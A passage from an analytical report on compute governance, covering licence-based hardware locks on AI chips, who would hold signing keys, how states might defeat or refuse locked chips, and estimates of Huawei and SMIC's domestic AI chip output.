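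*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more versatile lock, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts a second processor, the guarantee processor, in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and passes all the chip's data and instructions through it. According to Ansari, the guarantee processor could count operations, record which data the developer used to train a model and stop the chip when a licence expired. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could burn fuses to disable the chip permanently.

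A FlexHEG could let the regime forbid large training runs while still letting a developer serve its customers, which would be useful if the regime wanted to restore the developer's compute in stages. The drawback is that everything depends on one processor and its enclosure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic went through the guarantee processor.

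Chipmakers already sell something similar for commercial reasons. Under Intel's On Demand scheme, customers buy licences to unlock extra functions in some of its server processors. The scheme shows that a company can build licence checks into a chip and that customers will accept them. But an Intel processor still does its ordinary work without the extra licence, and the scheme only has to deter customers who might avoid paying. A lock on AI chips would have to withstand a government that owned thousands of them and could study them in its own laboratories.

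### Who holds the keys

If the backing state issued the licences, it would keep renewing them for its developer. If a single foreign government issued them, it could use them to threaten any country that had bought the chips. Several proposals therefore divide the power to sign licences. Petrie suggests, for example, that a chip might require signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. The FlexHEG proposal would require approval from all or a majority of a defined group of governments.

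The number required also determines how many governments have to agree before they can shut a developer down. In a group of nine, the rules would work as follows:

| Rule | Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop renewal |
|---|---|---|
| All must sign | 9 | 1 |
| Two-thirds must sign | 6 | 4 |
| A majority must sign | 5 | 5 |

The backing state can't keep its developer running by itself under any of these rules. With a two-thirds rule, it would have to persuade five other governments to sign, and four opponents could block the licence. Requiring all nine to sign would make revocation easiest, but it would also make the system easiest to abuse. The backing state could retaliate by refusing licences for its rivals' chips, and every developer in the world would need the consent of every government in the group.

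A government's failure to answer a renewal request has the same effect as a refusal. A cyberattack, a change of government or an unrelated dispute could stop renewals for developers that had obeyed all the rules. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the open questions about a closely related idea, in which several governments would have to approve a training run before it could begin. Ansari rates that idea as speculative and notes that no prototype exists.

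The lock's security also depends on where the chip stores the issuer's public key. In the firmware design, the key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. Whoever controls the manufacturer could therefore release a version with a different key or no lock. If the United States were shielding an American developer, it could order Nvidia to do this, whatever the other governments had agreed. Petrie's 2025 design builds the public keys into the circuits, so nobody could replace them after the chip left the factory. The other governments would still have to make sure that the manufacturer had built in the right keys.

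Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs might come to trust the same chip if each designed and made its own guarantee processor to a shared specification, and all traffic passed through both. If the two processors' outputs differed, the device would lock. A hidden flaw that one bloc had put in its processor would be useless unless the other bloc's processor had it too. They expect the duplication to raise the cost of the security hardware from perhaps 5 percent to 10 percent. They advise against letting one bloc make the only guarantee processor for the other's chips, since that bloc could exploit a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism to restrict those chips unexpectedly.

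### How long should a licence last?

A licence that the issuer has already signed stays valid after the regime revokes the developer's permission to operate. The length of the licence therefore sets the speed of the cutoff. It also sets how much computing the developer can still do. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak speed could perform this much work on one full licence:

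| Licence length | Operations before the cluster stops |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 × 10²³ |
| 7 days | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 days | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 90 days | 6 × 10²⁵ |

With weekly licences, the cluster would stop before it reached half of the 10²⁵ limit, but with monthly licences it could reach twice the limit, and a developer close to the end of a training run could probably finish it. Licences would expire at different times on different chips. If the expiry dates were evenly spread, half the cluster would stop in the first half of the period, so training would slow down well before the last chip stopped.

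Stored licences extend these times. An owner who keeps one spare weekly licence per chip can compute for up to two weeks, enough for a 20,000-chip cluster to approach 10²⁵ operations. Owners have a legitimate reason to keep spares, which prevent an interruption if the next licence arrives late. Petrie proposes that regulators issue more licences only after the chip has provided signed proof that it used the earlier ones.

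Short licences stop a banned developer quickly, but they can also stop other users if the licensing service fails. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud disrupted services for about 15 hours. If the licensing service failed for that long, about 60 percent of chips on one-day licences would run out, compared with about 9 percent on weekly licences, assuming chips held no spare licences and expiry times were evenly spread. Permanently losing the issuer's private keys would be far worse, because no chip's licence could ever be renewed. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the keys in widely separated places, though each extra copy is another that could be stolen.

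The regime could issue month-long licences to a developer with a good record and day-long licences to one under investigation. Shorter licences would leave the chips running but ensure that a later revocation took effect quickly. The regime could also attach conditions to each renewal. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, told Knight that a developer might have to reach a minimum score on a safety evaluation before it could deploy a model.

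Chip licences would also be easy to restore. If the developer gave in, the issuer could sign new licences that day and the chips would resume work, without anyone having to arrange shipments or send engineers back. The developer would therefore have more reason to comply than under a sales ban, which can take months to undo.

### How soon could locked chips exist?

No manufacturer is known to ship an AI chip that stops without a renewed licence. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* noted in December 2024 that some firms could remotely deactivate certain chip features, but that no widely deployed technology could stop an unauthorised user from running an exported AI chip. Nvidia still says its chips have no kill switches.

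The firmware lock would be the quickest to build. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could produce a working demonstration in three months and a more robust version in six, and that manufacturers could deploy it within a year. He called the development time a rough estimate because chipmakers don't publish the details needed to refine it. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has the necessary security features, but doesn't specify how much secure memory is free. Petrie thought the task was probably simpler than one Nvidia completed in 2021, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. A licence meter only has to count, whereas the mining limit had to recognise a particular kind of work.

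Locks built into the hardware would take longer. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years, mainly to protect the chips against physical tampering. It proposed starting with firmware, then adding seals that would show inspectors if someone had opened a chip, and eventually making chips that resist tampering without inspections.

Ansari gives the same 18 months to four years for research and development, and adds four years for enough locked chips to enter use. If the work began in January 2027, locked chips would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari takes these figures from the CNAS researchers, so they are not a new forecast. Ansari's study, dated April 2026, classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes, which suggests that the industry made little visible progress in the two years after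 CNAS wrote.

The rollout could plausibly take four years. If the world's AI computing capacity kept doubling every nine months and every new chip had a lock, locked chips would provide half of the total after nine months and about 97 percent after four years. The other 3 percent would include every AI chip that exists today. Those chips would still work, and a state could gather many of them in one place.

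Delay also increases the number of unlocked chips. At the same rate of growth, total capacity would increase fourfold in 18 months and about fortyfold in four years, and none of the chips added in that time would have hardware locks. O'Gara and colleagues therefore favour methods that can also work on existing chips, such as firmware updates, though these work only if the owners install them.

### Why the lock has to come first

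A developer that expects to lose its permission to operate has no reason to install an update that would let other countries stop its chips. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install the update, or make it a condition of the warranty or of future chip purchases. But a state-backed developer's own government would not compel it to do so. A cutoff would also have already ended the developer's purchases and repairs, so the regime could offer it only the chips that it was trying to withhold.

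The chips would also have to require licence renewals from their first day, before any dispute. If a chip ran without licences until someone turned the lock on, the developer could block that instruction as easily as it could block a command to shut down. CNAS argues that once the most powerful chips contain the necessary security features, governments need not use them immediately. Governments could delay strict conditions for renewal, with the issuer approving nearly all renewals automatically at first, but they could not delay the requirement to renew.

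The issuer would therefore have to run the licensing service for years before the regime refused a renewal as a penalty. It would need a list of every locked chip and its owner, secure storage for its keys, and staff to restore the service when it failed. Routine renewals would at least expose faults before an emergency.

Governments could encourage chipmakers to build the locks by promising them access to certain export markets. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed that the US Commerce Department make this offer to companies that added specified security features. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had shown interest in such an exchange in October 2023, when it asked for technical ways to limit the training of dangerous models and said that chips with those limits might be exempt from export controls.

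The H200 sales to China were a chance to try this. More than six months passed between Trump's announcement and the first large deliveries, which by Petrie's estimate was long enough to write a robust firmware lock. BIS did not make one a condition of the sales. Adding a lock to the delivered chips now would require their Chinese owners to cooperate.

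## Could a determined state defeat the locks, or refuse to buy locked chips?

A state that openly backs a developer can try to unlock chips without the constraints on a smuggler, who has to work in secret, with few engineers and little room for failure. The state may hold tens of thousands of locked chips, so it can ruin hundreds in experiments and keep its laboratories working on the rest for years.

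O'Gara and colleagues divide chip owners into those who would spend little on defeating the locks and fear discovery, those who would spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery, and those who would spend heavily without caring who knew. Petrie designed his 2025 off-switch mainly against a private group with a billion dollars that wants to secretly unlock 10,000 chips or more. He treats a state that attacks the chips openly as the "ambitious" case. Such a state may have helped to make the chips, may know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography, and may already own the specialised tools.

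Spending a billion dollars to unlock 20,000 chips comes to $50,000 each, about the price of an H100 with its share of a server. A smuggler with that much money might as well buy more chips, but a state under a cutoff can't easily do that, so it could have reason to pay several times as much to unlock the chips it has.

The state could also study the first locked chips as soon as they arrive, years before any dispute. O'Gara and colleagues expect manufacturers to fix known weaknesses in each new generation of chips, perhaps every two years, so attackers would have to start again. But a state under a cutoff no longer receives new generations, so its engineers can keep working on the same design.

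### Weaknesses and proposed defences

The proposals anticipate five broad kinds of weakness:

| Weakness | Proposed defence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the firmware or circuits that check licences | Outside review, mathematical proofs for the most critical parts, several different lock designs on each chip | A mistake that nobody finds before the chips ship |
| Physical tampering | Thousands of locks per chip, sealed enclosures that erase keys when someone opens them | An owner with many spare chips to practise on |
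| Stolen signing keys | Keys divided among several governments and kept in secure hardware | A stolen key works exactly like a lawful one |
| Insiders at the manufacturer or the issuer | Background checks, supervised production, random tests of finished chips | A flaw in the design itself, which every chip shares |
| Hoarded licences | Licences that fit only one random number and lapse when the chip powers off | Licences already in use when the regime revokes permission |

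Sealed enclosures are harder to build for AI chips than for the products that already use them. O'Gara and colleagues note that most research on protecting hardware concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release heat while still keeping tools out. The enclosure also keeps out the technicians who would normally repair the machine.

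False alarms could be expensive too. If each chip's enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 20,000 chips would have five or six a day. If every alarm permanently disabled a chip, the cluster would lose a tenth of its chips each year, probably more than it would lose to ordinary failures.

### Why the cost per chip matters most

The cost of unlocking a whole cluster has two parts:

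total cost = cost of finding a method + (number of chips × cost of using it on one chip)

Repeating physical tampering on every chip could take prohibitively long. If a team needed a day for each chip, one team would take 55 years to unlock 20,000 chips. A hundred teams would take about 200 days, which a rich state might consider acceptable.

Petrie's thousands of locks make the work riskier as well as slower. Suppose that engineers had to disable 5,000 locks on a chip, and that each attempt had a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the chip undamaged. The share of chips that survived would be:

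0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

The engineers would ruin about 150 chips for each one they unlocked. But if they raised their success rate to 99.99 percent, about 61 percent of the chips would survive. The protection therefore depends heavily on the engineers' success rate, which nobody has measured.

Ansari judges that altering thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a state. That is probably right for a full cluster, but the state might unlock only part of one. With 2,000 unlocked H100s, a developer could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about two months.

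Whoever holds a stolen signing key can sign licences for all the chips, at no extra cost per chip. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of US officials, including the commerce secretary. A US government review the next year found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

Dividing the keys would make theft harder. If six of nine governments had to sign each licence, thieves would need to break into six separate systems. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would unlock only some of them.

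Microsoft could cancel its stolen key, but the regime would struggle to do the same. In Petrie's 2025 design, the matching public keys are part of the chip's circuits, so a stolen key would work for as long as the chips did. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could issue an update with a new key, but the state would not install it.

A software mistake can spread just as widely. Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining is the nearest commercial precedent for a lock on its processors. Within weeks of introducing it, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit from one model of graphics card. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that removed it from most of the others. A state trying to defeat a licence lock would be far better equipped than a mining company.

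Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture the most serious threat from a state, because one hidden flaw could affect an entire production run. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test one in every thousand finished chips, chosen at random, in great detail. If saboteurs had altered 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. If they had altered 20,000, the chance would be almost 100 percent, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the flaw. Such sabotage would be easiest for a state whose own companies design or make the chips, so it is a greater worry if the backing state is the United States than if it is a Gulf state.

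### What researchers have tested

Nobody is known to have tested a licence lock on an AI chip against a serious physical attack. Ansari reports that neither Petrie's off-switch nor the FlexHEG, the sealed second processor that would supervise an AI chip, had undergone such a test by April 2026. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, an article on the forum LessWrong, engineers demonstrated an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024, but the device was not ready for use and no active projects were developing it. A demonstration does not show how long a device would withstand people trying to break it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the FlexHEG proposal, concedes that early versions may have to compromise on security.

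Independent researchers have broken related products. Many server processors contain secure enclaves, protected areas meant to keep data safe even from the machine's owner. Ansari lists a series of successful attacks on Intel's SGX enclaves. In October 2025 academics from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that they had broken newer enclaves from Intel and AMD with equipment costing less than $1,000. Manufacturers generally don't promise that an enclave will withstand a sophisticated attack by someone with physical access to the machine. RAND researchers found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 also do not protect the processor's operation from physical attack.

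These results show that experienced companies have repeatedly overestimated their own protections, and that outsiders found the faults only after the products were on sale. They don't prove that Petrie's off-switch would fail, because many attacks on enclaves work by extracting a secret, and his main design stores none on the chip. O'Gara and colleagues recommend trying existing protections on AI chips, or on programmable test chips if the big designers won't cooperate.

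### Would evidence of tampering be enough?

Ansari argues that locks that a state could defeat would still be enough if an attack left traces for inspectors to find, as in nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't physically stop a country from diverting uranium, but it makes secret diversion risky by counting the material and looking for signs of interference.

Aarne and Petrie describe how inspectors could do the same for chips. A registry would record who owned each chip and where it was. Inspectors would examine a random sample, and owners would have to explain any period when a chip had been switched off. The sample could be small. If a state had tampered with 200 of its 20,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one tampered chip.

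Such evidence would be most useful before a revocation, while the regime still had something to withhold. If inspectors found that a state was taking chips apart, the regime could shorten the state's licences or hold back its next shipment.

Once the state has openly refused to shut down its developer, it can also expel the inspectors. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Even if inspectors stayed, proof of tampering would add little, because everyone would already know that the state was defying the regime.

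Aarne and Petrie assume that other states can deter detectable attacks by threatening to retaliate. In this case, the other states would already have imposed their main penalty, the cutoff, so they would need another one, such as wider trade sanctions. Evidence of tampering could help them estimate how many chips the state had unlocked, and it might persuade hesitant governments to keep the rest of the cutoff in place. But it would not stop the unlocked chips from running, so if the state openly defied the cutoff, the locks would have to withstand its attacks.

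### China's suspicion of the H20

A state can avoid having to defeat the locks by refusing to buy locked chips. China's response to chips with no known lock shows how it might respond to locked ones.

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced it expected to resume sales of the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. The regulator told Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and submit supporting documents (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

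According to TRT World (2025), the regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no technical evidence, but the proposals in Congress were real, so Beijing could treat the feature as a security risk even though Americans had only discussed it.

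Chinese authorities then began to discourage the use of American chips. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones.

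Security was probably not the only motive, because the guidance also brought customers to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. China's refusal was not absolute either, since its companies bought licensed Hopper chips in 2026. China will apparently accept chips it distrusts when it needs them enough. But a chip with a proven foreign lock would be a much greater risk, and Beijing could justify a ban with proof rather than suspicion.

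### Nvidia's case against kill switches

A few days after the summons, Nvidia answered both Beijing and Washington in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argues that a built-in means of disabling chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. It notes that hospitals use its processors in scanners and that air-traffic radar depends on them. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

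Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting government agencies listen in. Security researchers found serious flaws in it, and few customers wanted a product with a government backdoor. O'Gara and colleagues also cite the Clipper chip as a warning that people may reject similar proposals for AI hardware.

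Some of these objections are weaker against a chip licence. Nvidia criticises controls that work without the owner's knowledge, but the buyer of a locked chip would know about the lock. The Clipper chip gave officials access to private messages, whereas a licence check only determines whether the chip runs. The locks need not affect medical scanners or radar, because Aarne and Petrie would put them only on specialised AI chips in data centres.

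Nvidia's objection that locks create a single point of failure is harder to answer. Even if a chip contained thousands of locks, all of them could depend on the same few signing keys, which an enemy might steal or destroy.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because a chip that a foreign government can stop is worth less to the buyer. Its argument could still be right, but this motive suggests that it might accept locks if it couldn't sell in a large market without them. It has already changed its position on tracking software.

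### The danger of misused keys

Some supporters of compute governance share these worries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, whose main authors include the AI hardware policy specialist Lennart Heim, describes remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven", as Ansari notes. It also warns that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse tools such as chip registries. In other work, Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield warned that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties, and that central control of compute could entrench existing inequalities of power.

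Other governments have reason to take that last warning seriously. Most AI compute runs finished models, many for businesses and public services. If an importing country's chips used weekly licences, a refusal to renew them could stop half the chips within days. Even if the keyholders intended to punish only one developer, they could shut down AI services across a whole economy.

The bargaining over chips and rare earths in 2025 suggests that governments would be tempted to use chip licences as leverage. Withholding licences would be a more powerful threat, because it would stop machines that the other side had already paid for and come to depend on. Nuclear inspection offers no precedent for remote shutdown, since the IAEA cannot turn off a member's reactors from abroad. Ansari doubts that states would give another body such power over their chips.

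Aarne and Petrie raise a different fear, that one state might secretly unlock its own chips and use them freely while other states' chips stayed restricted. If changes to the rules required that state's signature, it could also block the others from lifting their own restrictions. They think even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make binding rules in hardware unacceptable to important states.

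### Shared keys and designs that rivals can inspect

Sharing control of the keys would reduce the danger of abuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest one arrangement in which a signature from any one of several major states would be enough to renew a licence. Disabling anyone's chips would then require all of those states to refuse to sign.

That would protect China or the United States from a hostile keyholder, but it would also let the backing state block a cutoff if it held a key. If that state held no key, or needed the signatures of several rivals, it would have good reason not to buy the chips. No voting rule can both guarantee a state's control over its own chips and let other states switch them off.

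A limited guarantee might be easier to accept. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow some computing, such as work on small clusters or running models an authority has confirmed to be safe. An importing state would then know that its hospitals and banks could keep running approved models during a dispute, while the regime could still stop large training runs. To be convincing, the permission would have to be irrevocable, so the regime could not withdraw it if an approved model later proved dangerous.

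Rivals such as the United States and China could also give each other the power to disable much of their AI compute. Neither could then use that power without expecting the other to do the same. Aarne and Petrie think this would give the country that was behind in AI some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. But each government would have to accept that its rival could disable its data centres.

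Inspectable designs address the separate suspicion that the chip does something its maker has not disclosed. Aarne and Petrie propose that engineers from rival countries design the security parts together, publish them and justify every choice. Publishing a finished design might not be enough, because experts have long suspected the National Security Agency of hiding subtle weaknesses in public encryption standards. Representatives of each bloc would also watch production, and the chips would go to randomly selected testing laboratories, so nobody could choose who examined a particular batch.

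These measures could make sabotage very difficult, but they could not rule it out. O'Gara and colleagues point out that hidden circuits become harder to find as chips grow more complex. Chip designers would also have to let foreign inspectors examine some of their most valuable products. Companies and governments might agree to this for a small security processor, but they seem less likely to accept it for an entire Nvidia chip. Petrie's off-switch would require inspecting the entire chip, because its locks would be spread throughout it.

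### Who would accept locked chips?

A state that imports its chips would be the most likely to accept locked ones, because it already depends on foreign suppliers and locked chips would be better than none. A shared key system with guaranteed access for ordinary services would also protect it from arbitrary decisions by a single supplier. It would have much less reason to agree if China offered it unlocked chips.

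China and the United States would probably accept foreign control over their chips only if they feared an AI race more than they feared each other. Aarne and Petrie illustrate this with a simple model in which each rival values winning the race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and has at most a 75 percent chance of winning if it breaks an agreement first. In this model, a perceived 10 percent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. Without that risk, breaking it would be worth up to 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13 times the present balance, so a government that dismissed the danger would have a reason to defect.

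If a government shields a developer after an international body has revoked the developer's licence, it has probably dismissed the danger or decided that the developer is worth the risk. The government might have accepted the locks years earlier, under different leaders or in exchange for better chips. The United States could, for example, offer China locked versions of the Blackwell chips that it has so far withheld. China would then have to weigh the chips' extra speed against the risk that they might one day stop working, and its decision would depend partly on how many chips it could make itself.

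## How much computing power could a determined state make for itself?

China comes closer than any other state to supplying its own developers, mostly with chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. But one developer needs only a small part of a country's supply, so Huawei's output could still be enough for a state-backed developer to keep training large models through a cutoff.

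### Printing fine lines with an older machine

SMIC can't buy EUV lithography machines, so it makes its best chips on DUV ones. The wavelength of the light limits how fine a line a machine can print in one exposure:

finest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. ASML's immersion DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nanometres.

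The finest wires on a "7-nanometre" chip are about 20 nanometres wide (the name is a marketing label). SMIC can get below the DUV limit by printing half the lines in one exposure and the other half in the gaps between them in a second. It can also coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two lines in place of one.

Every extra step takes machine time and adds a chance of error. If a chip needed 30 extra steps and each spoiled 1 percent of the chips, about a quarter would be lost. The method can also pack transistors only so densely. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

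Defects hurt AI chips more than phone chips, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of working pieces is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² AI processor would have a yield of 12 percent. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two pieces of about 665 mm², and its successor, the Ascend 950, joins two of about 400 mm². The same calculation gives yields of 18 percent for the larger piece and 35 percent for the smaller. SMIC doesn't publish its real yields, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller pieces to improve them. The smaller pieces also made the chip weaker. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the 950 has a lower total processing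 performance than the 910C it replaces.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei sells the 950 in two versions. The 950PR has slower memory and suits the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's prompt. The 950DT has faster memory, which helps with training and with generating the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026 and that demand would probably exceed this.

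Huawei doesn't say how many chips it has made. Baptista and Pan's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* gives figures from the market research firm IDC, which counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips of all models shipped in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon together shipped about 380,000 more. Nvidia still shipped 678,000 in China, though IDC did not specify the models or whether it counted smuggled chips.

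Some forecasts for China look much higher. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* cites a TrendForce forecast of 5 million high-end AI chips for all of 2026. IDC's total for the first half, including Nvidia's chips, was 2 million, so TrendForce was probably counting imports too.

Rising prices show how short the supply is. The price of Huawei's 950PR chip rose by about 20 percent after DeepSeek released its V4 model, which it had adapted to Huawei's chips. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the price of the 950DT above 250,000 yuan ($37,255) in September, 20 to 50 percent more than Huawei had quoted two months before. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, a Bloomberg report, gives the increase as 60 percent. The 950DT now costs nearly as much as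 Nvidia's B300, which Epoch AI prices at roughly $40,000. The B300's peak speed is almost seven times as high. A government under a cutoff would pay these prices, and other Chinese buyers would have to wait.

### Converting Ascends into H100s

Epoch AI compares the two companies' output by expressing every chip as a fraction of an H100:

H100 equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

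It uses speeds for 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second and an Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion, so a 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C can't work directly with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI therefore compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's, which makes it about 0.79. Its median estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

| Chip | Number made | H100 equivalents |
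|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C, with memory hoarded or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT, with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT, with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's output for the year is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100 equivalents, about 26 times as much.

McGuire's median scenario has Huawei producing one million chips in 2026, and the aggressive scenario has it producing two million, with each total split equally between the 910C and the 950. By Epoch AI's conversion, these totals would equal about 650,000 and 1.3 million H100s. McGuire estimates that even the aggressive total would be only 4 percent of Nvidia's output, falling to 2 percent in 2027.

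Forecasters disagreed more about 2025. The US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected Huawei to finish 200,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI's later estimate is 800,000. The low figures were probably wrong, because IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei shipments in the first half alone. However, some of those chips may have come from stock, and many contained processors that TSMC had made.

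All these conversions use the chips' rated speeds. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100 in practice, compared with 79 percent by rated speed. If every Ascend chip fell short by the same proportion, the total for 2026 would drop from 880,000 to about 670,000.

### How much one developer would need

To judge a cutoff, it is more useful to estimate what a single developer could train if its government gave it first claim on domestic chips than to compare Huawei with Nvidia, which shows which chipmaker is ahead.

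Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, which achieved 30 percent of their peak speed. Suppose a developer reached the same percentage with the 240,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can equip with Chinese HBM in 2026. At 16 bits each performs about 500 trillion operations a second, so in 90 days they would perform:

240,000 × (5 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations

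The developer could train a model using about 2.8 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which is more than half the estimated compute for Grok 4 and 28 times the usual regulatory limit of 10²⁵. With a tenth as many chips, it could still reach almost three times the limit.

The calculation leaves out the difficulty of making so many chips work together, and the 240,000 may be too high. But a tenfold error wouldn't change the conclusion for a regime meant to hold a developer below 10²⁵. If the regime were only meant to keep the developer well behind its rivals, China's chip output would be much less of a problem, since Nvidia's is growing so fast.

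### Memory

High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else does in 2026. Until now the company has relied largely on foreign memory, some of it smuggled and some stockpiled before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese suppliers and smugglers.

CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, makes stacks of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that only 20 to 30 percent of these stacks work, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. In tests, the working ones performed more like SK hynix's previous generation. Each stack has several layers of memory, and one bad layer can ruin it. If bad layers caused all the failures in eight-layer stacks, a yield of 25 percent would mean that each layer had an 84 percent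 chance of working, and a yield of 70 percent would mean a 96 percent chance. CXMT could therefore greatly increase its output by making each layer slightly more reliable.

Tom's Hardware reported in November that no Chinese company could yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, which casts doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips. CXMT plans to produce limited amounts by the end of 2026 and expand in 2027, and is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package the memory. XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since early 2024 but has not confirmed that it is producing anything. Huawei says it designs its own memory but won't say who makes it.

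Sources disagree about the 950PR's memory. Tom's Hardware describes it as HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the cheaper, slower kind found in phones, because the modules in a published photograph sit too far from the processor for HBM. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei has already found a way to make half its chips without scarce HBM, though the slower memory makes them poor at training.

Supply should grow quickly. Epoch AI uses forecasts by SemiAnalysis in which CXMT's HBM production rises from 30,000 wafers (silicon discs on which chips are made) a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could then make about a million H100 equivalents a year, still around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If China's memory industry grew as fast as the most optimistic forecasts suggest, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

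Smuggling could add to this. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provide in 2028. This would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible, and would raise Huawei's output to about 11 percent of Nvidia's. A single developer would need far less than that.

### SMIC's capacity

Processors are less scarce than memory, even at SMIC's yields. A standard wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm². At a yield of 35 percent, 50 work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s at two dies each. To make 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year, SMIC would need 60,000 wafers, or 5,000 a month.

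SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre-class and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to increase this production fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. Huawei's phones and other companies' chips use some of this capacity, but even 20,000 wafers a month is four times what Huawei's Ascend chips would need.

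However, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months at TSMC. A government that responded to a cutoff by ordering more chips would wait most of a year for the first of them. But if foreign suppliers stopped selling chemicals or parts to SMIC, the developer would still receive chips for a while, because eight months' worth would already be in production.

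### The machines China bought, and the ones it is building

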